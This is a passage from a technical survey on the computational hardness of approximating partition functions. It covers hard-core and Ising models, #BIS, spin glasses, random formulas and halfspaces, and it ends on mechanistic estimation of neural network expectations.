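Approximation above the threshold becomes NP-hard again on bipartite graphs if the partition function includes only balanced independent sets, which contain equally many vertices from each side. Narang and colleagues prove this for graphs of maximum degree $\Delta$ with sides of equal size. They join Sly-type gadgets so that a configuration has more weight when neighbouring gadgets share a phase. Without the balance condition, the heaviest pattern would give every gadget the same phase. With it, half the gadgets must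 be in each phase, and the heaviest pattern divides $H$ into two equal halves with as few edges as possible between them. Finding such a division is NP-hard. The balanced partition function has the same threshold as the hard-core model on general graphs, with an FPTAS below $\lambda_c$ and no FPRAS above it unless NP = RP.

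## Phase transitions that do not make estimation hard

The ferromagnetic Ising model is a counterexample to the idea, suggested by the hard-core results, that approximating a partition function becomes hard wherever a model has a phase transition. It has the same tree threshold as the antiferromagnet, $(\Delta-1)\tanh|\beta|=1$, yet in 1993 Mark Jerrum and Alistair Sinclair found an FPRAS for it. *The Ising Partition Function* (2017) notes that their algorithm works on every graph and for every positive $\beta$.

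### The ferromagnet as a sum over edges

When $\beta$ is large, most of the weight is on configurations in which nearly all spins agree. These form two phases, one mostly $+1$ and the other mostly $-1$. If every division of a graph into equal halves cuts at least $cn$ edges, the balanced configurations have total weight at most $2^n e^{-2\beta cn}$ times that of the all-plus configuration. When $2\beta c>\ln 2$, this bound is exponentially small, so Glauber dynamics takes exponential time to cross from one phase to the other.

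Jerrum and Sinclair's algorithm does not use spins at all. Since $\sigma\sigma'$ is either $+1$ or $-1$, each edge factor can be written as

$$e^{\beta\sigma\sigma'}=\cosh\beta\,(1+t\,\sigma\sigma'),\qquad t=\tanh\beta.$$

Multiplying out the factors for all $m$ edges gives one term for each subset $A$ of the edges. Now sum over the spins. If a vertex touches an odd number of edges in $A$, its two spin values cancel and the term vanishes. If it touches an even number, it contributes a factor of 2. Therefore

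$$Z=2^n(\cosh\beta)^m\sum_{A\text{ even}}t^{|A|},$$

where $A$ is even if every vertex touches an even number of its edges. On the square, the only even subsets are the empty set and the whole cycle, so $Z=16\cosh^4\beta\,(1+t^4)$. This equals the earlier $2e^{4\beta}+12+2e^{-4\beta}$.

For a ferromagnet $t$ is positive, so the new sum is a partition function and a Markov chain can sample from it. Adding or removing one edge of an even subset makes two vertices odd, so Jerrum and Sinclair let the chain visit all subsets but multiply the weight by a small factor $\tau$ for each odd vertex. A uniform field on the spins produces the same kind of penalty. With no field, one can choose $\tau=1/n$ and discard the samples that are not even. At least 64% of the weight stays on even subsets. Let $T$ be a set of $k$ vertices. Before the penalty, the subsets whose odd vertices are exactly $T$ weigh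 at most as much as the even ones, because the ratio of the two weights is the average product of the spins in $T$, which is at most 1. There are at most $n^k/k!$ such sets $T$, the penalty multiplies each one's weight by $n^{-k}$, and $k$ is always even, so the total weight is at most $1+\frac1{2!}+\frac1{4!}+\dots\approx1.54$ times the even part.

This chain mixes in polynomial time because it has no bottleneck. A route from a subset $A$ to a subset $B$ switches the edges on which they differ, one path or cycle at a time. At any stage, let $C$ be the current subset and $C'$ the subset obtained from $A$ by switching exactly the differing edges not yet switched. Together $C$ and $C'$ use the same edges as $A$ and $B$, so $t^{|C|}t^{|C'|}=t^{|A|}t^{|B|}$. Only the two ends of the stretch being switched can add penalties, and these reduce the product of the weights by a factor of at most $n^4$.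 Since $C$ and $C'$ also determine $A$ and $B$, no step lies on too many routes.

The same argument fails for spins. If we change all-plus to all-minus one vertex at a time, both $C$ and its partner have unequal spins across every edge between changed and unchanged vertices. The loss is exponential in the number of these edges.

The 1993 algorithm is slow in practice. *An Õ(n^2)-Time Sampler for Zero-Field Ferromagnetic Ising Models* (Feng, Guo and Zhang, 2026) gives the algorithm's running time as $O(m^2n^4(m+\log(1/\varepsilon)))$, which is more than $10^{22}$ steps for 1,000 vertices and 3,000 edges. It was still the fastest sampler for the model without a field until that paper introduced one that takes about $n^2$ steps for fixed $\beta$, up to logarithmic factors. The new sampler uses the random-cluster model, another distribution over edge subsets, which Guo and Jerrum had already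 used to sample the ferromagnet.

For an antiferromagnet $t$ is negative, so every even subset with an odd number of edges has negative weight. A triangle gives $8\cosh^3\beta\,(1+t^3)$, and at $\beta=-1$ the second term cancels 44% of the first. For 100 separate triangles, the signed sum is about $10^{-41}$ of the sum of the absolute values, so an estimate from samples weighted by absolute value would need to be impossibly precise. The difficulty extends beyond this method. *Approximating Pairwise Correlations in the Ising Model* (2018) gives an FPRAS for the average product of two chosen spins in a ferromagnet, but proves that in an antiferromagnet even deciding whether this average is positive or negative is #P-hard. Bipartite graphs avoid the problem because all their cycles have even length.

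Fields can make some terms negative again in a ferromagnet. A field $h_v$ at vertex $v$ gives a factor $\tanh h_v$ when $v$ is odd. If all fields favour the same spin, the factors can all be made positive and the algorithm still works. If some favour $+1$ and others $-1$, some terms are negative, and nobody knows whether an FPRAS exists.

### Matchings

A matching is a set of edges that share no vertices. Give a matching with $k$ edges weight $\gamma^k$. On a tree, let $r$ be the probability that the root is unmatched and $r_i$ the same probability for its $i$-th child in that child's own subtree. The root is either unmatched or joined to a child that has no partner of its own, so

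$$r=\frac{1}{1+\gamma\sum_i r_i}.$$

With $d$ children at every vertex, the fixed point satisfies $d\gamma\hat r^2=1-\hat r$. The slope there is $-d\gamma\hat r^2=-(1-\hat r)$, which has absolute value below 1 for every $\gamma$. The recursion also cannot settle into alternating between two distinct values $x$ and $y$, because if $x=1/(1+d\gamma y)$ and $y=1/(1+d\gamma x)$, then $x+d\gamma xy=1=y+d\gamma xy$, so $x=y$. Matchings therefore have no phase transition on the tree.

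Estimation is correspondingly easy. Sinclair, Srivastava and colleagues (2014) note in *Spatial mixing and the connective constant* that a Markov chain approximates the partition function in polynomial time for every $\gamma$ and on every graph, with no limit on the degree. Their deterministic algorithm needs only a bound on the connective constant, the rate at which the number of self-avoiding walks grows with their length. This constant can be small even when a few vertices have very many neighbours. The exponent in the algorithm's running time grows roughly like $\sqrt\gamma$, because for large $\gamma$ the slope is about $1-1/\sqrt{d\gamma}$ in size, so influence fades slowly.

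Matchings also give a family of edge-unit networks for which estimation is easy at every fixed $q$ below 1. Each network has one input bit for each edge of a graph and one hidden unit for each pair of edges that share a vertex, and it fires when the chosen edges form a matching. If every vertex has six neighbours, each input feeds ten hidden units. For networks of that degree in general, the boundary between easy and hard estimation is at $q_c\approx0.265$.

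### Bipartite graphs and #BIS

Sly's reduction leaves open the problem of approximately counting the independent sets of a bipartite graph. This problem, known as #BIS, has been unresolved for more than twenty years. As of November 2026, it had neither an FPRAS nor a proof that approximation is NP-hard, according to Liu and Yin (2026), *Approximating #BIS in exp(Õ(n^{1/3})) Time*.

Jin-Yi Cai and colleagues proved that, for every fixed $\Delta\ge3$ and every $\lambda$ above the tree threshold $\lambda_c$, approximating the partition function on bipartite graphs of maximum degree $\Delta$ is at least as hard as #BIS. Below $\lambda_c$, Weitz's algorithm applies, and only one side needs a degree bound. At $\lambda=1$, for example, Liu and Lu found an FPTAS for bipartite graphs in which the vertices on one side have at most five neighbours, however many those on the other side have.

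Many other problems are equivalent to #BIS, including computing the partition function of the ferromagnetic Ising model with fields in both directions and counting stable matchings (pairings of two groups in which no two people would both rather have each other). Researchers conjecture that these problems have no FPRAS but are easier to approximate than counting the solutions of a logical formula.

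The connection with the ferromagnet appears if we sum over one side of the graph. Call the sides $L$ and $R$, and let $N(S)$ be the set of neighbours of $S\subseteq L$. Once $S$ is fixed, any subset of $R\setminus N(S)$ can join it, so $S$ has weight

$$W(S)=2^{|R\setminus N(S)|}.$$

On the square with $L=\{1,3\}$, the weights are 4 for the empty set and 1 for each of the other three sets, which add up to 7. The pair $\emptyset,\{1,3\}$ has product 4 and the pair $\{1\},\{3\}$ has product 1, so vertices 1 and 3 tend to be in or out together. In general

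$$W(S\cap S')\,W(S\cup S')\ge W(S)\,W(S'),$$

a property that Liu and Yin refer to as log-supermodularity. Vertices on the same side cooperate, as neighbouring spins do in a ferromagnet.

Cooperation also makes the heaviest configuration easy to find. Finding the largest independent set takes polynomial time on bipartite graphs but is NP-hard on general graphs. Sly's proof, by contrast, relies on the heaviest pattern of phases being hard to find.

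Liu and Yin use log-supermodularity to approximate the count in time $\exp(O(n^{1/3}\log^{4/3}n))$ at fixed accuracy. The best approximation algorithm before October 2026 took time $2^{0.2372n}$, and the subexponential SAT algorithms of that month reduced this only to about $2^{n/\sqrt{\log n}}$. Liu and Yin's algorithm fixes the states of the vertices in $L$ one at a time, which gives a tree of partial choices, each with its own partition function. A random walk moves up and down this tree, guided by rough estimates of these partition functions. The complete choices at the bottom have exact weights, so errors in the estimates slow the walk without biasing its result. An error of a factor $e^b$ multiplies the running time by only $e^{O(b)}$.

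The rough estimates come from maximising a lower bound on $\log Z$. For log-supermodular weights this bound is concave, so every local maximum is global. A parameter $w$ controls how detailed the search is. If $L$ has $d$ vertices, the estimate of $\log Z$ is off by at most $dw^2/4+1/8$ and takes time $\exp(O(\log^2 d/w))$ to compute. Setting $dw^2$ equal to $\log^2d/w$ gives the exponent $1/3$. Liu and Yin report that GPT-6 Pro suggested the first construction of this kind in October 2026.

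Reducing the error in each $\log Z$ to $O(\log n)$ in polynomial time would give an FPRAS. There is also some evidence that general graphs are harder. A sampler for the hard-core model on general graphs that was as fast as Liu and Yin's, including at fugacities close to $\lambda_c$, would solve SAT on inputs of length $s$ in about $\exp(s^{3/5})$ time, far faster than the October algorithms.

### Expanding around each phase

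Estimating the partition function is easy for some bipartite graphs at fugacities far above $\lambda_c$. Narang (2026) recounts in *Separations between #BIS and #IS* that Jenssen, Keevash and Perkins proved this for expanders. A bipartite graph with $N$ vertices on each side and maximum degree $\Delta$ is an expander if, for some fixed $\alpha>0$, every set $S$ of at most $N/2$ vertices on one side has at least $(1+\alpha)|S|$ neighbours. In an expander at high fugacity, nearly all the weight belongs to independent sets that lie almost entirely on one side.

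Consider the sets that are mostly on the left. Let $S$ be the few occupied vertices on the right, which we can treat as defects. They force their neighbours on the left to be empty and leave the rest free, so

$$Z_{\text{left}}=(1+\lambda)^N\sum_{S}\frac{\lambda^{|S|}}{(1+\lambda)^{|N(S)|}},$$

where the sum covers sets $S$ made up of small clusters. Two defects belong to the same cluster if they share a neighbour, or if a chain of such pairs links them. Different clusters block different vertices, so the weight of $S$ is the product of the weights of its clusters.

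A cluster of $k$ defects has at least $(1+\alpha)k$ neighbours, so its weight is at most $(1+\lambda)^{-\alpha k}$. At most about $(e\Delta^2)^k$ such clusters contain a given vertex. If $(1+\lambda)^\alpha$ is much larger than $\Delta^2$, the weights shrink faster than the number of clusters grows, and the cluster expansion of $\log Z_{\text{left}}$ converges. Summing the clusters of size up to about $\ln(N/\varepsilon)$ approximates $\log Z_{\text{left}}$ to within about $\varepsilon$. There are only polynomially many such clusters when $\Delta$ is fixed, by the same count as in polynomial interpolation.

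Single defects give the first correction to $\log Z_{\text{left}}$, which is $N\lambda/(1+\lambda)^\Delta$. Take $N=1{,}000$, $\Delta=3$ and a fugacity of $\lambda=50$, more than twelve times $\lambda_c$. The correction is then 0.38, so a typical independent set in this phase has at most one defect.

The other phase has its own expansion, and $Z\approx Z_{\text{left}}+Z_{\text{right}}$ because independent sets close to neither phase have negligible weight on an expander. For the square, the calculation is exact. At $\lambda=10$ each side contributes $11^2=121$, and subtracting 1 for the empty set, which is included in both, gives $Z=241$.

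Random regular bipartite graphs are expanders, so these algorithms cover the same kind of graph on which Glauber dynamics mixes slowly and which forms the core of Sly's gadget. Approximating the partition function of a single gadget is therefore easy, and the hardness comes from connecting many of them. For large enough fixed $\Delta$, Kocurek, Oveis Gharan and Tjowasi in 2026 extended the result to every fugacity by dividing the partition function into slices within which the two phases no longer compete. *Algorithmic Pirogov-Sinai theory* (2018) instead treats regions of a lattice, where suitable boundary conditions select one phase.

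Without expansion, the known guarantees are weaker, but they are enough to separate bipartite graphs from general ones. Narang's argument concerns a connected bipartite graph with $n$ vertices in total, each with exactly $\Delta$ neighbours. Now let a defect be an edge with neither end occupied. An independent set $I$ has exactly $\Delta(n/2-|I|)$ defects. Choose $n-1$ edges that form a tree connecting all the vertices. Given the state of one vertex and the list of defects in the tree, we can work out $I$, because each tree edge that is not a defect has exactly one occupied end. So at most $2\binom{n-1}{j}$ independent sets have $j$ defects in the tree, and each weighs at most $\lambda^{n/2-j/\Delta}$. Summing over $j$ gives

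$$2\lambda^{n/2}\le Z\le2\lambda^{n/2}\left(1+\lambda^{-1/\Delta}\right)^{n-1}.$$

On a $\Delta$-regular bipartite graph, each side is a largest independent set, and the formula $2\lambda^{n/2}$ is within a factor of $(1+\varepsilon)^n$ of $Z$ if $\lambda\ge\varepsilon^{-\Delta}$. Narang proves that achieving the same accuracy on all $\Delta$-regular graphs is NP-hard when $\lambda$ is large enough, because such an estimate would give the approximate size of the largest independent set, which is NP-hard to find. This polynomial-time separation between bipartite and general graphs needs only P ≠ NP. Narang's second separation, for exponential-time algorithms, relied on a strong form of the exponential-time hypothesis that the October 2026 algorithms refuted.

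### Negative fugacities

When $\lambda$ is negative, the weights $\lambda^{|I|}$ alternate in sign and no longer define a probability distribution, but their sum $Z_G(\lambda)$ is still useful. Suppose each vertex of a graph $G$ stands for a bad event that has probability $p$ and is independent of all the events that are not its neighbours. James Shearer showed that, for small enough $p$, the chance of avoiding every bad event is at least $Z_G(-p)$, and that this bound is the best possible. For four events arranged in a square with $p=1/4$, the bound is $1-1+\frac18=12.5\%$. If all four events were independent, the chance of avoiding them would be 32%.

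The limit on $p$ comes from the tree recursion. With $\lambda=-x$ and $R=-s$, a fixed point has to satisfy

$$x=s(1-s)^{\Delta-1}.$$

The right side is largest at $s=1/\Delta$, so there is no fixed point in the relevant range when $x$ exceeds

$$\lambda^*=\frac{(\Delta-1)^{\Delta-1}}{\Delta^\Delta}.$$

This is $4/27\approx0.148$ for $\Delta=3$ and 0.067 for $\Delta=6$. The slope at this point is $+1$, whereas at $\lambda_c$ it is $-1$ and the ratios begin to alternate between levels. Beyond $-\lambda^*$, the ratio keeps falling as the tree gains levels. For $\Delta=3$ and $\lambda=-0.16$, it is $-0.16$ for a single vertex, $-0.32$ for a tree with five levels, $-0.86$ with eleven and about $-8$ with twelve. The partition function of the twelve-level tree is therefore negative, since $Z$ is $1+R$ times the weight with the root empty.

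Patel and Regts, and independently Harvey, Srivastava and Vondrák, found FPTASes for $-\lambda^*<\lambda<0$. Galanis, Goldberg and Štefankovič (*Inapproximability of the Independent Set Polynomial Below the Shearer Threshold*) proved that below $-\lambda^*$, approximating $|Z|$ on graphs of maximum degree $\Delta$ is NP-hard, even to within a factor of $c^n$ for some $c>1$. They combine trees into small graphs whose ratio $R$ at one vertex is arbitrarily close to any chosen real number. Attaching such a graph to a vertex replaces its weight $\lambda$ by that number. Two well-chosen weights suffice to simulate an antiferromagnetic model on graphs with three neighbours per vertex, where Sly and Sun had already proved hardness. The threshold is the point where cancellation can make $Z$ zero or negative, and is unrelated to long-range correlations.

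### When phases are hard to compare

With positive weights, the difficulty of estimation above a transition comes from comparing competing phases. In a ferromagnet without a field, the two phases are mirror images and have equal weight. On a bipartite expander, the expansions give the weight of each phase. Joining Sly's gadgets creates exponentially many patterns of phases, and finding the heaviest pattern is as hard as Max-Cut.

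The Potts model generalises the ferromagnetic Ising model to $q$ colours, with extra weight for each edge whose endpoints share a colour. For $q\ge3$, on typical regular graphs, a phase without a dominant colour can compete with the $q$ phases that have one, and no symmetry relates its weight to theirs. *The C-3PO Framework* (2026) recounts that approximating the Potts partition function for $q\ge3$ is #BIS-hard, but it also gives low-temperature algorithms for graphs with few sparse cuts or no short cycles.

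Knowing the largest configuration does not always make the comparison easy. Narang gives an example in which we take any graph $G$ with $n$ vertices and attach one new vertex to each of them. The new vertices form a largest independent set, but the partition function of the enlarged graph is

$$(1+\lambda)^n\,Z_G\!\left(\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\right),$$

so estimating it is as hard as estimating $Z_G$ at fugacity $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. If $G$ can have maximum degree 6, this is NP-hard for every $\lambda$ above 3.22.

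## Random instances: spin glasses, random formulas and random halfspaces

The hardness theorems describe the worst graphs of a given degree, and Sly built such graphs from very large gadgets. A neural network starts with random weights, so it is natural to ask how hard estimation is on a random instance, where an algorithm may fail on a small fraction of instances. Averages over random instances are often easy to compute, but they can be far from the value for a typical instance.

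### Random halfspaces and two kinds of average

A layer of $k$ ReLU units without biases reads $n$ inputs. Unit $i$ has weights $v_i$ and is active when $v_i\cdot x>0$, so the inputs $x$ that activate it form a halfspace, one side of a plane through the origin. All the weights and inputs come from a standard normal distribution. With the weights fixed, $V$ is the probability over the inputs that all $k$ units are active. This is the fraction of the input space that lies in all $k$ random halfspaces.

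Flipping the sign of $v_i$ replaces its halfspace with the opposite one. All $2^k$ choices of signs are equally likely, and the resulting intersections fill the space without overlapping, so the average of $V$ is exactly $2^{-k}$.

Many of these intersections can be empty. With $n=2$ and $k=10$, ten lines through the origin cut the plane into 20 sectors, so only 20 of the 1,024 sign choices give a non-empty intersection. The average of $1/1024$ comes from a 2% chance of getting a sector that covers, on average, a twentieth of the plane. In $n$ dimensions, a classical formula for the number of pieces gives

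$$\Pr[V>0]=\frac{1}{2^{k-1}}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\binom{k-1}{i},$$

which is the chance of fewer than $n$ heads in $k-1$ tosses of a fair coin. At $k=2n$ it is exactly $1/2$. For $n=100$ it is 99.998% at $k=150$ and 0.08% at $k=250$.

Physicists call the logarithm of an average the annealed value and the average of the logarithm the quenched value. The quenched value is at most the annealed value. It describes typical instances, whereas a few exceptional instances can dominate the annealed value. When $V$ can be zero, the median of $\log V$ replaces the quenched value. The annealed value of $\log V$ is $-k\ln2$ for every $k$, even when the intersection is almost always empty.

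The typical volume falls below the average well before $k$ reaches $2n$. Let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between two weight vectors. Both units are active with probability

$$\frac14+\frac{\arcsin c}{2\pi},$$

so the pair changes the volume by a factor of about $1+\frac2\pi c$ compared with independent units. In high dimensions $c$ is a random number of size about $1/\sqrt n$. There are about $k^2/2$ pairs, and their combined effect on $\log V$ has variance

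$$s^2\approx\frac{2k^2}{\pi^2n}.$$

The combined factor must average to 1, so its typical value is about $e^{-s^2/2}$. With $n=1{,}000$, the typical volume is roughly a third of $2^{-k}$ when $k=100$ and about 10,000 times smaller than $2^{-k}$ when $k=300$.

$V$ is still easy to estimate for every set of weights, random or not, because an intersection of halfspaces is convex. In 1989, Dyer, Frieze and Kannan found a randomised polynomial-time algorithm that approximates the volume of any convex body to any relative accuracy. The algorithm depends on convexity, which is lost if the inputs are strings of $\pm1$ or if the network has more layers.

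### The Sherrington–Kirkpatrick spin glass

A spin glass is a magnet in which some pairs of spins prefer to agree and others prefer to differ, at random. In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick (SK) model, every pair of $n$ spins interacts:

$$Z(\beta)=\sum_{\sigma}\exp\Big(\frac{\beta}{\sqrt n}\sum_{i<j}g_{ij}\sigma_i\sigma_j\Big),$$

where the couplings $g_{ij}$ are independent standard normal numbers. The inverse temperature $\beta$ sets the strength of the interactions. Averaging each factor over its coupling gives $\mathbb{E}[Z]=2^n e^{(n-1)\beta^2/4}$.

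The easiest task is to estimate $\log Z$ to leading order, with an error per spin that vanishes as $n$ grows. The standard deviation of $\log Z$ over the couplings is at most $\beta\sqrt{n/2}$, while $\log Z$ is proportional to $n$, so at each $\beta$ the same estimate of $\log Z$ per spin works for almost all instances. For $\beta\le1$ this estimate is the annealed value, $\ln2+\beta^2/4$.

For larger $\beta$ the annealed value is too high. At $\beta=4$ it is 4.69 per spin, while a typical $\log Z$ is at most about 4.05 per spin. This bound holds because the double sum divided by $\sqrt n$ is a normal variable of variance $(n-1)/2$ for each configuration, and the largest of $2^n$ such variables is very unlikely to exceed $0.84n$. The correct formula, which Giorgio Parisi found and Michel Talagrand proved, gives $\log Z$ to leading order at every $\beta$ without using the values of the couplings.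 By contrast, Sly and Sun's theorem rules out any polynomial-time method that estimates $\log Z$ per vertex to within a small constant on every graph above the threshold.

Estimating $Z$ itself is more demanding. For $\beta<1$, Aizenman, Lebowitz and Ruelle showed in 1987 that $\log(Z/\mathbb{E}[Z])$ is approximately normal, with variance

$$\tfrac12\left(-\ln(1-\beta^2)-\beta^2\right)$$

and mean equal to minus half of that. At $\beta=0.5$ the standard deviation is 0.14, and at $\beta=0.9$ it is 0.65. So below $\beta=1$ the annealed formula already gives $Z$ to within a constant factor on most instances. The worst-case trick of improving accuracy by using many copies fails here, because several separate copies of an SK instance do not form a typical SK instance.

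Reaching any chosen accuracy requires reading the couplings. *On Zeros and Algorithms for Disordered Systems* (Bencs, Liu and Regts, 2025) uses Barvinok's interpolation to give an algorithm that does this in time $n^{O(\log n)}$ for almost all $\beta<1$. *Color Coding for the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick Model* (Harbuzova, Lepsveridze and colleagues, October 2026) gives a deterministic algorithm that takes polynomial time at every fixed $\beta<1$.

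Their algorithm starts from the sum over even edge subsets that Jerrum and Sinclair used for the ferromagnet, with a weight $t_{ij}=\tanh(\beta g_{ij}/\sqrt n)$ on each edge. These weights have random signs, so the terms for different subsets are uncorrelated and their mean squares simply add. All the copies of a shape with $v$ vertices and $e$ edges together have a mean square of at most

$$\beta^{2e}\,n^{v-e}.$$

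Only disjoint cycles have $e=v$. Every vertex that touches four or more edges adds at least one to $e-v$, and each unit of $e-v$ brings a factor of $1/n$. Long cycles contribute little when $\beta<1$. The algorithm therefore keeps only subsets with $O(\log n)$ edges and a bounded number of vertices that touch four or more edges.

There are still about $n^{O(\log n)}$ such subsets, too many to list. To sum over them quickly, the algorithm gives each vertex one of $K=O(\log n)$ colours, counts only the subsets whose vertices all have different colours, and rescales the result. A program that builds a cycle one vertex at a time then has to store the set of colours used so far, and the number of possible sets, $2^K$, is polynomial in $n$. Averaging over polynomially many colourings gives an accurate estimate. Harbuzova and colleagues credit the choice of expansion and the central argument to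 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

*Polynomial-time classical algorithms for mean-field models up to the glass transition* (Schmidhuber and Zlokapa, 2026) independently reached the same threshold, and *Approximate Counting for Mixed p-Spin Glasses in Weak External Fields* (2026) uses a cluster expansion. Polynomial-time samplers already existed for every fixed $\beta<1$, but the proven bound on their total variation distance from the Gibbs distribution shrinks only slowly as $n$ grows. *Sampling from the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick Model up to Criticality* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for every $\beta<1$, simulated annealing brings this distance below any chosen power of $1/n$ in about $n^2\log n$ steps. The annealing runs Glauber dynamics while slowly raising $\beta$ from 0. The paper also describes a proof by OpenAI that plain Glauber dynamics mixes in about $n^{5/3}$ steps at $\beta=1$.

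No known polynomial-time algorithm approximates $Z$ to within a constant factor above $\beta=1$, and Bencs and colleagues describe $\beta=1$ as the believed boundary between tractable and intractable. The evidence is weaker than an NP-hardness proof. It includes El Alaoui, Montanari and Sellke's theorem that no stable algorithm can sample above $\beta=1$, where "stable" means that a small change in the couplings changes the output only slightly. Such a change completely alters the Gibbs distribution.

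The difficulty differs from that in Sly's construction, where even an approximately best pattern of phases is hard to find. In the SK model, Andrea Montanari's algorithm finds a configuration whose exponent is at least $1-\varepsilon$ times the maximum, assuming a property of Parisi's formula called full support. *A Fully Polynomial Approximation Algorithm for the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick Model* (Herman, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2026) makes the running time polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ as well, under the same kind of assumption.

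Computing $Z$ exactly is hard at any fixed $\beta>0$. *Computing the partition function of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model is hard on average* (Gamarnik and Kızıldağ, 2018) adds a random field to each spin, rounds the inputs to a fixed number of digits, and proves that if a polynomial-time algorithm gives the exact answer on a fraction $1/n^{c}$ of instances, for some constant $c$, then P = #P. The proof treats $Z$, modulo a large prime, as a polynomial in its inputs. From any hard instance, it constructs a family of random-looking instances whose answers determine a polynomial in one variable, and this polynomial gives the answer to the hard instance. Without the field, the paper proves a similar result for exact arithmetic on real numbers, but only for algorithms that succeed on slightly more than three quarters of instances.

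| Task for the SK model | $\beta<1$ | $\beta>1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\log Z$ to leading order | annealed formula | Parisi's formula |
| $Z$ to any relative accuracy | polynomial time | believed hard, no proof |
| $Z$ exactly, with random fields | hard on average unless P = #P | hard on average unless P = #P |

Counting and sampling may have different thresholds in models whose spins interact in groups of $p\ge3$. Schmidhuber and Zlokapa's algorithm estimates the partition functions of these models up to the static glass transition. This is beyond the point where the Gibbs distribution breaks into exponentially many separate clusters and local Markov chains are expected to fail. For spins on a sphere, Bencs and colleagues put that point at a constant $\beta$, while their counting method works up to $\beta$ of order $\sqrt{\log p}$. In the worst-case theory, counting and sampling are equivalent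 because one can fix some spins and count again. This argument doesn't carry over to random instances, because fixing spins creates fields and the result is no longer a typical instance of the original model. Du and colleagues caution that a recent quantum-inspired algorithm samples inside the clustered phase, so it is unclear where sampling becomes hard.

### Random formulas and the Ising perceptron

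A random 3-SAT formula has $n$ variables and $m$ clauses, each containing three randomly chosen variables, each negated with probability $1/2$. A random assignment satisfies a clause with probability $7/8$, so the average number of solutions is $2^n(7/8)^m$, which grows exponentially with $n$ as long as the density $m/n$ is below about 5.19. But physicists' calculations put the satisfiability threshold, the density above which almost no formula has a solution, at about 4.27. Ding, Sly and Sun proved the corresponding prediction for $k$-SAT, in which clauses have $k$ variables, for all large $k$.

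The typical count is below the average at lower densities too, for the same reason as with halfspaces. Compared with independent clauses, two clauses that share one variable multiply the expected number of solutions by $50/49$ if they require the same value for it, and by $48/49$ if they require opposite values. The number of such pairs is proportional to $n$, so the ratio of the average count to the typical count grows exponentially in $n$.

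The satisfiability threshold of random $k$-SAT for large $k$ is about $2^k\ln2$ clauses per variable. In 2024, Zongchen Chen and colleagues gave polynomial-time algorithms that approximate the number of solutions up to clause densities of $2^k$ divided by a polynomial in $k$. For $k=2$, belief propagation computes the correct marginals on typical formulas throughout the satisfiable range.

The Ising perceptron is the halfspace problem with inputs restricted to strings of $\pm1$. A solution is a string that activates all $k$ units. Krauth and Mézard predicted in 1989 that solutions disappear at $k\approx0.833n$, although the average number of solutions, $2^{n-k}$, stays above 1 until $k=n$. Ding and Sun proved that solutions exist below the predicted threshold with probability bounded away from zero, and Brice Huang proved in 2024 that they disappear above it. Both proofs assume a condition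 that so far has only numerical support.

For random formulas well above the satisfiability threshold, an estimator that always answers "no solutions" is almost always right. Proving that a particular formula has no solutions is much harder. As *More data speeds up training time in learning halfspaces over sparse vectors* (2013) recounts, Uriel Feige conjectured in 2002 that, at any large constant density, no efficient algorithm can find such proofs for most random 3-SAT formulas. The best algorithm the paper reports for this task needs a density of order $\sqrt n$. If the conjecture is true, an efficient estimator can be accurate on typical formulas without being able to guarantee an upper bound on the number of solutions of a given formula.

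A similar gap exists for the SK model. Du and colleagues call a sampler certifiable if a fast test on the couplings can confirm that the sampler will work. Earlier proofs gave certifiable samplers for $\beta<1/2$ because they relied on checkable properties of the coupling matrix. The proof for all $\beta<1$ relies much more on the randomness of the couplings and provides no such test. An analogous guarantee for random networks would not carry over to a trained network, whose weights are no longer random.

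### The matching sampling principle

Alignment Research Center has proposed a standard for estimators that applies to random and trained networks alike. Let $M_\theta(c,x)$ be the output of a network, or any other program, with parameters $\theta$. The estimator has to average over the input $x$ for a given value of the second input $c$, called the context. The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that every architecture $M$ has an estimator $\mathbb{G}_M$, and every $\theta$ has an explanation $\pi$ of length $O(|\theta|)$, that meet three conditions for every $\varepsilon>0$:

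1. $\mathbb{G}_M(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)$ takes time at most $O(1/\varepsilon^2)$ times that of one run of $M_\theta$.
2. Its squared error, averaged over random contexts, satisfies
$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(\mathbb{G}_M(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big]\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$
3. It is mechanistic.

The right side of the inequality is the squared error of sampling with $1/\varepsilon^2$ random inputs. Without the context, the principle would be trivial, because the explanation could state the answer. A short explanation cannot list the answers for exponentially many contexts.

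The Center has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but it illustrates the idea with a program on $n$-bit inputs. Suppose a rough structural argument suggests that the average output is 0, but the program then outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1, whereas a mechanistic estimator should give $100/2^n$, because it has no information about the program that connects the tested inputs to the others. If the program does always output 1, the Center expects there to be a short explanation for this.

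Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, calls the two kinds of reasoning inductive and deductive, and points out that deductive estimates can be very poor. There are about $7\times10^{21}$ valid Sudoku grids, but treating the row, column and box rules as independent gives an estimate of $3\times10^{-5}$. Making every box valid first and then treating the row and column rules as independent gives about 15,000.

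In a random instance, the random weights or clauses are the context and $\theta$ is empty, so there is nothing to explain and the estimator needs no $\pi$. The Center regards such instances as the base case for trained networks.

### Multiply by one factor, then project

The halfspace and 3-SAT problems both require averaging a product of simple random functions, $F(c_1,x)\cdots F(c_k,x)$. For halfspaces, $F(c_i,x)$ is 1 if unit $i$ is active and 0 otherwise. For 3-SAT, it is 1 if the assignment $x$ satisfies clause $i$ and 0 otherwise. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes a method that processes one factor at a time. It keeps a simplified description $g$ of the product so far, multiplies it by the next factor exactly, and then simplifies the result. The Center calls the exact step deduction and the simplification projection. Cumulant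 propagation, which beats sampling on wide random networks, is also a deduction–projection estimator.

The simplest version for halfspaces keeps only a constant $a$. Multiplying by a halfspace and averaging halves it, so after $k$ steps the estimate is $2^{-k}$, the annealed value. The next version keeps a linear function $a+b\cdot x$. Scale each weight vector to length 1. Since a normal input satisfies $\mathbb{E}[F(v,x)\,x]=v/\sqrt{2\pi}$, multiplying by a halfspace and taking the best linear approximation gives

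$$a'=\frac a2+\frac{b\cdot v}{\sqrt{2\pi}},\qquad b'=\frac b2+\frac{a\,v}{\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

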